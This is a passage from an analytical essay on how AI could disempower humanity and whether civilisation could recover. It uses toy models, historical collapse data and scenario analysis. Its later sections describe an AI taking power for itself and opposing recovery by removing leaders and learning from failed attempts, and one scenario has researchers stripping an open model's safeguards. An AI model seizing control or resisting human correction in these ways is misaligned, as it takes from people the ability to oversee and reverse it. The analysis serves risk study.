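Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which people destroyed threshing machines. The American screenwriters' union has already demanded rules on the use of AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation. He can imagine two hostile blocs, one of people whose incomes depend on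 the AI industry and the other of people it has displaced.

He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because political systems differ. The European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI.

This evidence shows more clearly that people resist than that resistance works. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Severe conflict could also cause further damage instead of restoring human influence. Kulveit and colleagues do address resistance, arguing that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who give in to it.

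The best reply to Jedlička is that opposition becomes less effective as people lose leverage. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, but an employer with AI workers could ignore it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even very harmful past regimes relied on people, and that this dependence eventually brought down those that failed to meet basic needs. A government with automated police and tax revenue from AI could ignore a protest.

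Differences between countries would help preserve human influence only if the more cautious countries could survive. If keeping people in charge slowed a country's growth by one percentage point a year, its economy would halve relative to its rivals' in about 70 years. Its independence would then depend on whether it could still defend itself. Deterrence could therefore let some countries keep human influence for a time after others had lost it.

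### Drift, threshold or stable end

A simple model shows when the loss of leverage would create a trap. Let *h* be people's share of influence over important decisions, from 0 to 1. Competitive pressure of strength *p* reduces it, while people try to recover the influence they have lost:

d*h*/d*t* = *h*ᵃ(1 − *h*) − *ph*

The exponent *a* describes how resistance depends on the influence people still have. If *a* = 0, people resist equally hard however little influence they have left. If *a* = 1, resistance weakens in proportion to influence. If *a* = 2, it weakens faster, which could happen if people need both money and the freedom to organise, and lose the two together. The table shows where influence settles if people start with all of it.

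| Pressure *p* | Resistance does not weaken (*a* = 0) | Weakens in proportion (*a* = 1) | Weakens faster (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 0.16 | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| 0.24 | 81% | 76% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 77% | 70% | 0 |

With *a* = 0 or 1, influence falls steadily as pressure rises over this range, and it recovers if pressure eases. With *a* = 2, there is a threshold at a pressure of 0.25, above which influence sinks towards zero instead of settling at a positive level. Zero is also stable in this case, because people with very little influence cannot regain it unless the pressure becomes very small.

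The reply to Jedlička's objection therefore works only if opposition weakens faster than influence itself. That is possible, but nobody has measured it, and early observations would hardly help because the three versions differ by only one or two percentage points at low pressure.

In the third version, recovery gets harder the longer people wait to act. If they act when they still have 40 per cent of influence, reducing pressure to below 0.24 is enough for a recovery. At 10 per cent they have to reduce it below 0.09, and at 1 per cent below 0.01. Correction could become difficult while most people's lives were still improving.

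The loss of human influence could be stable even if the arrangements among AI systems kept changing. These systems might compete with one another, and one kind of machine economy might replace another many times. When Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", they are describing the position of humans, not the arrangements among machines.

### Expectations that change the outcome

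Unlike budworms, people respond to forecasts, including forecasts about AI. Jedlička draws on the Thomas theorem, a sociological principle that beliefs about a situation have real consequences even when they are false. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, whether or not it has arrived.

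Expectations could counter gradual disempowerment by leading people to organise early, while they still have most of their leverage. In the model above, this would be the easiest time to act. But expectations also cause the fall in investment in human skills that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which helps bring about the dependence people fear.

Whether restraint and deterrence last can also depend on what rivals believe about each other. If every party to an AI treaty expects the others to cheat within two years, each has a reason to prepare its own breach now. A state that wrongly believes its rival is about to achieve dominance may attack a harmless data centre. Publishing inspection results could prevent both mistakes by giving the parties the same information.

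This makes it hard to assign any of these regimes a fixed exit rate. A widely believed estimate may raise or lower the rate it describes.

### What the four candidates leave out

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios include conditions that none of the four candidates describes.

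In "The Plateau", progress slows because developers run out of good training data and investors lose interest. Nobody has to agree to this limit or enforce it, so it avoids the main weakness of restraint. In the scenario, progress levels off in late 2026, but METR found it accelerating at that time, so the timetable has already failed. A technical limit could still appear later, at a higher level of capability, and would last until someone found a way round it.

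The scenario has two endings, depending on the result of one last, very large training run. If the run disappoints, the AI industry shrinks and society has time to adapt. If it succeeds, an open-weight developer matches the result four months later, close to the lag Mozilla measured. The developer releases its model with safeguards, a group of researchers removes them, and criminals use the altered model for automated hacking on a huge scale. By 2029 society has settled into constant vigilance.

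Mutual deterrence would not help much against such attackers, because many are anonymous and none needs a large data centre that a rival could threaten. This regime depends instead on heavy spending on cyber defence and policing, and it could last as long as the defenders kept up with the attackers.

In "Big AI", AI systems become indispensable by 2026, and by 2027 deepfake crises push the United States towards restricting open models. A few companies then come to dominate, and in one ending even governments cannot challenge them. Some people still hold a great deal of influence, so this is not gradual disempowerment of humanity as a whole, and a measure like *h* could stay high while almost everyone lost influence. The restrictions that lead to this outcome also resemble restraint, so a rule that slows the spread of dangerous capabilities may also strengthen the companies that already have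 them.

These stories stop in 2029, so they describe how regimes might begin but not how long they would last. They still give a reason not to infer the next regime from present conditions. In "The Plateau", the histories that lead to a quiet adjustment and to permanent cyber conflict are identical until the final training run is complete.

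## Recoverable regimes: collapse, rebuilding and reversal

Humanity could suffer a severe setback from AI and still recover. A regime is recoverable if the people living under it, or their descendants, can regain the range of possible futures that existed before it. "Recovery" can also mean a return to earlier living conditions or levels of technology, and a society can achieve one kind of recovery without the others.

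Living conditions do not necessarily worsen when a state collapses. Grist, an environmental magazine, quotes the collapse researcher Luke Kemp as saying that the fall of Rome "may have barely been perceptible" to a peasant in Spain. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) adds that some collapses left most people better off, because many premodern states were so unequal and predatory.

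A civilisation's long-run prospects can also stay worse after everything else has recovered. A rebuilt civilisation might have all its old machines but have used up the fuel and metal that its successors would need after another collapse. People might also live comfortably, with better technology than ever, under an AI system that will never give back control. A setback is fully recoverable only if the chance of a good long-run future can return to its earlier level, and recovery can be partial. If that chance was 60 per cent before a collapse and 45 per cent after rebuilding, a quarter of it has been lost.

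### Repeated collapse

A rebuilt civilisation can collapse again, so the chance of rebuilding once differs from the chance of eventual success. One modeller has represented this as a family of Markov chains. The states are extinction, a struggle for survival just after a catastrophe, preindustrial society, industrial society, a time of perils, a multiplanetary civilisation and an interstellar one. In the time of perils, a civilisation has weapons that could destroy it but no self-sustaining settlements elsewhere. The modeller assumes that an interstellar civilisation is secure, so it and extinction are the two absorbing states.

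In the cyclical version, the probabilities stay the same however many collapses have happened. In the decay version, they depend on the number of earlier collapses, mainly because each civilisation uses the most accessible resources first. A third version divides the time of perils into years of progress, so a depression can set civilisation back by a decade without destroying it.

The modeller later revised the cyclical version, dropping the struggle for survival on the grounds that survivors would almost certainly get through it, and separating the present time of perils from all later ones. This lets users treat later attempts as different from ours without estimating separate probabilities for each one.

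A simplified example shows how much it matters if the chance of lasting security falls after each collapse. Suppose each civilisation has a 30 per cent chance of reaching lasting security, a 10 per cent chance of dying out and a 60 per cent chance of collapsing and starting again. If *S* is the chance of eventual success, then *S* = 0.3 + 0.6*S*, so *S* is 75 per cent. If the chance of security instead halves after every collapse, while the chance of extinction stays at 10 per cent and the chance of another collapse rises to make up the difference, the chance of eventual success falls to about 45 per cent.

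| Civilisation | Success by this point, constant chances | Success by this point, halving chances |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 48% | 39% |
| Third | 59% | 42% |
| Fourth | 65% | 44% |
| No limit | 75% | 45% |

In the decaying version, success is less likely but there are more civilisations, an average of 5.5 instead of 2.5, because failed attempts mostly lead to another collapse. The prospects get worse each time, although an observer might take the long series of recoveries as a sign of resilience.

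The versions also differ on how bad a collapse is. With constant chances, a civilisation that has just collapsed still has a 75 per cent chance of eventual success, so nothing is lost in the long run. With halving chances, the first collapse lowers the chance from 45 to 25 per cent, which makes it almost half as bad as extinction by this measure. The modeller's own rough estimates for the revised model give a 52 per cent chance of becoming interstellar from the present and 23 per cent from a preindustrial state, so falling back that far would be 56 per cent as bad as extinction.

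If the decay is fast, the number of attempts limits humanity more than the time available does. Saving resources for later civilisations would then be more useful than helping the next one recover quickly.

These models were not designed for AI. They represent a lasting world dictatorship as an adjustment to the probabilities, whereas the section on lock-in discussed how it might become a separate state.

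### Ageing states

Historical data can test whether the risk of collapse stays constant. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes an analysis of 324 premodern states by a team led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Resilience reports that a second database, with 291 polities, showed the same pattern.

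If each state's risk of ending stayed constant but some states were weaker than others, the weak ones would end first and the average risk among the survivors would fall with age. A rising risk therefore suggests that at least some states become more fragile as they age. The levelling off could mean either that states stop becoming more fragile or that only unusually strong ones remain.

The rise could partly come from gaps in the records, though. Historians are less likely to know about a state that lasted five years than one that lasted 200, and missing short-lived states would make young states look safer than they were. The main database, which Kemp compiled and describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), includes only states whose institutions could work without a charismatic ruler, which may exclude more of the short-lived ones. An earlier study of 42 empires found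 no effect of age.

Kemp also explains that the end of a state in the data can be anything from a full collapse of institutions to a new dynasty taking over the same government. The findings are therefore evidence about how long political orders last, but they provide little evidence on whether people could rebuild afterwards.

A state that forms after a collapse may be shorter-lived than the one before it. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer model to simulate Old World empires. In the simulation, small independent states that began with few people collapsed after around 500 years, when there were no longer enough elite positions for those who wanted them. States that formed after such a crisis started with larger populations, so they ran short of elite positions sooner and lasted only about 200 years. This result follows from the model's assumptions,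 but it shows how a quick recovery could bring on the next crisis sooner.

### Slower recovery before Pueblo transformations

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for fragility within particular societies. Tree rings in timbers from archaeological sites in the US Southwest show the year people felled each tree, which gives an annual record of building over eight centuries. The record covers five transformations, in which building slumped and people changed their beliefs, social practices and styles of art and architecture.

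The team measured autocorrelation in moving windows, usually 60 years long. It rose before four of the five transformations, as expected if the society was recovering more slowly from disturbances. When the team compared each series with 1,000 randomised versions, the combined probability of such trends arising by chance alone was 0.0038. The variance of building activity rose too. Climate alone did not explain the timing, since harvests had often been poor without a transformation following.

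The prosecutor's fallacy is a concern because the team examined only periods that ended in a slump. The randomised series show that the trends are unusual, but they don't show how often similar trends appeared in societies that carried on as before. Archaeological evidence of increasing violence late in three of the periods makes the team's interpretation more plausible.

After the earlier slumps, people started building again in new places and new styles, so they recovered their ability to build without restoring the old regime. But the last transformation, in the late 1200s, came during a severe climatic downturn without a clear rise in the warning signs. The entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners area, and their recovery depended on being able to move to places to the south and southeast.

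### Frequent shocks and faster recovery

Over longer periods, repeated setbacks may make populations better at recovering. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. The study estimated population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, assuming that more people leave more material behind.

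The median downturn lasted 98 years, and about a fifth lasted more than 500. The team scored each downturn on its depth and on how much of the loss the population had made up by the end. The median recovery was about 78 per cent of the loss. Populations with more frequent downturns had shallower ones and recovered more fully. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups, which may have given them more practice.

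However, the way the team measured frequency could explain part of this result. For each downturn, the team divided the running count of downturns in the region by the length of that downturn. A region's third downturn therefore scores 60 per millennium if it lasted 50 years but six if it lasted 500. Short downturns may also be shallow because they had less time to deepen, so frequency and depth could be linked even if people learned nothing from earlier downturns.

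Forests show a similar pattern. *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* (Cole, Bhagwat and Willis, 2014) combined long-term records and found that forests regrew faster where disturbances had been more frequent. Regrowth was faster in Africa and Central America, perhaps because droughts, hurricanes and ancient civilisations had disturbed forests there more often. *A systematic review of ecological attributes that confer resilience to climate change* reports that a history of moderate fishing can also speed the recovery of fish populations.

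This can be reconciled with the evidence that slowing recovery is a sign of danger. The Pueblo study followed societies within a single period, as problems built up over decades, whereas the radiocarbon and forest studies compared responses over centuries or millennia. A society can become more fragile as a crisis approaches even if its descendants learn from the crisis. Cole and colleagues warn that many modern, human-caused disturbances are unlike the natural ones to which forests have adapted.

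Some damaged ecosystems recover within decades, as some lakes did after phosphorus cuts, but the grassland at Cedar Creek did not. A history of frequent droughts would prepare people for AI-related setbacks only if the same skills and institutions helped with both.

### The case for rebuilding

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) draws on work by Lewis Dartnell and Haydn Belfield to make the most detailed argument that survivors could restore industry. If a collapse were so severe that people went back to hunting and gathering, Rodriguez expects that agriculture would return quickly in a suitable climate, because it arose independently in several regions once the climate stabilised after the last ice age.

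Industrialisation is harder to judge because it began only once. Rodriguez's main estimate is that, if history ran again, industrialisation would begin 10,000 years after agriculture on average. Rodriguez's pessimistic estimate is 90,000 years, assuming that Britain's industrial revolution came unusually early by luck. But survivors would have ruins, books and inherited customs, and Rodriguez guesses how much each would change the speed of recovery.

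| Factor | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover materials, less depleted resources | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All factors multiplied | about 3 | 90 |

Dividing the two averages by these totals gives a recovery time of roughly 100 to 3,700 years in the main case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic one. If recovery and natural extinction occur at constant rates, with average waits of *T* and *M* years respectively, the chance that recovery comes first is *M*/(*M* + *T*). Rodriguez uses an extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of the human genus, and puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent.

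Most of the speed-up comes from the factor for institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, recovery would take about 1,100 to 18,000 years in the main case and 10,000 to 165,000 in the pessimistic one. Even a 165,000-year recovery would have an 84 per cent chance of success at the same extinction rate. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends less on speed than on the assumptions that natural extinction is this rare and that nothing else could stop recovery permanently. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone rules out only extinction rates above one in 14,000 a year. At that rate, Rodriguez's pessimistic case gives a chance of recovery between 32 and 93 per cent, depending on how long rebuilding takes.

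Jehn (2024) estimates recovery time from history instead. Going from hunting and gathering to established agriculture took about 2,000 years, developing a complex preindustrial society about 2,500, and industrialising about 500. The total is around 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500). These figures describe typical transitions under good conditions, so they don't measure how likely each transition is. Jehn expects survivors to regain preindustrial society if the environment is still suitable, but is much less sure that they would industrialise again.

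### What survivors might lack

The most common objection to the idea that survivors could rebuild is that they would have too little coal. Jehn points out that people have already used much of the easily accessible coal and metal that started the first industrial revolution. Rodriguez replies that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850, and that people could reach the mine's coal without advanced technology. Charcoal could replace some coal, and survivors could melt down scrap metal from abandoned cities.

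This reply is good for the first collapse but weaker for later ones. Rodriguez accepts that resources might be enough to rebuild once or a few times but not many times, which is the assumption behind the decay version.

Knowledge may be harder to replace than fuel. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. But books and surviving examples do not always preserve the practical skill needed to use them. People on the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, and for centuries builders had mostly lost the ability to make concrete, even though Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Small populations also lose skills more easily, because fewer students match or surpass their teachers.

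Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020, and warned when publishing it that parts were probably substantially wrong. By then Rodriguez thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years, which would undermine the assumption that agriculture returns quickly.

### Reversing an AI-related setback

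A setback caused by AI might leave buildings, farms and libraries intact, which would make recovery much easier than after a nuclear war. But people would need practical skills that they may have stopped using. If a profession stops training newcomers and its members are spread evenly over a 40-year career, half will have retired after 20 years and all after 40. Hospitals or power companies could slow the loss of skills by having some staff regularly do the work without AI.

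People also need to be able to switch AI systems off or replace them. Being able to shut a system down is little use if doing so would stop food deliveries, because people might reasonably prefer a bad system to starvation. This dependence is a social form of hysteresis. Replacing systems one region or industry at a time would reduce the disruption, provided other systems could take over their work.

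Dispersed power helps because an unaffected country can assist the others. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years by using technology other countries had already developed, a change that typically took much longer. After a worldwide collapse, nobody could provide such help. Similarly, a country that had kept its own experts and an independent power grid could help others recover from a failure of shared AI systems. If every country used the same systems, all might need help at once.

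The remaining condition is that no powerful actor is trying to prevent recovery. The table gives four examples.

| Setback | What people would have to restore | Who might oppose recovery |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted cyberattack destroys power grids | Equipment and technical skills | The attackers, if they are still active |
| People gradually lose influence to AI | Human skills and bargaining power | Companies and governments that benefit |
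| A dictator rules through loyal AI systems | Independent control of the armed forces | The dictator and those systems |
| An AI takes power for itself | Human control over the AI | The AI |

The ecological and historical evidence is most relevant to the first case, once the attack is over. In the last two cases, whoever caused the setback is still present and has the means and motive to stop people from reversing it.

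### An opponent that responds

Organisms can also hinder an ecosystem's recovery, as when sea urchins keep a reef bare or established shrubs keep grass from returning. Unlike these organisms, a capable AI or a dictator could anticipate attempts at recovery and target the parts most likely to work, removing the leaders and destroying the resources they need.

Repeated attempts to regain control are less likely to succeed if the opponent learns from each failure. If people try once a decade, with a 10 per cent chance each time, they have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding within a century, and if they keep trying they will eventually succeed. But if the opponent learns enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the probability that they ever succeed is only 19 per cent, however many times they try. People learn from failure too, so the result depends on which side improves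 faster and on how much each can observe of the other.

The estimates for rebuilding don't account for this kind of opposition. Rodriguez considers whether survivors might ban technology by force, but doubts that anyone could enforce the ban worldwide without advanced weapons and surveillance. That is reassuring after a collapse that destroys such technology, but after an AI takeover the technology would still exist and the AI would control it.

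Escape would also be harder. The last farmers of the Four Corners could escape local conditions by moving away, and people in a regional dictatorship can sometimes do the same. If a regime controlled the whole planet, refugees would have nowhere to rebuild, and no independent country could help those who stayed.

The AI or dictator may eventually fail, ending this opposition, but people can recover only if some are still alive. Suppose a hostile AI regime lasts 1,000 years on average (*T*), and humans under it would survive 200 years on average (*M*). If the yearly risks of regime failure and human extinction are both constant, the chance that the regime fails first is *M*/(*M* + *T*), or 17 per cent. If humans would survive 1,000 years on average, the chance rises to 50 per cent. The survivors would still have to rebuild, but without an opponent, so the evidence from earlier collapses would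 be a better guide to their prospects.
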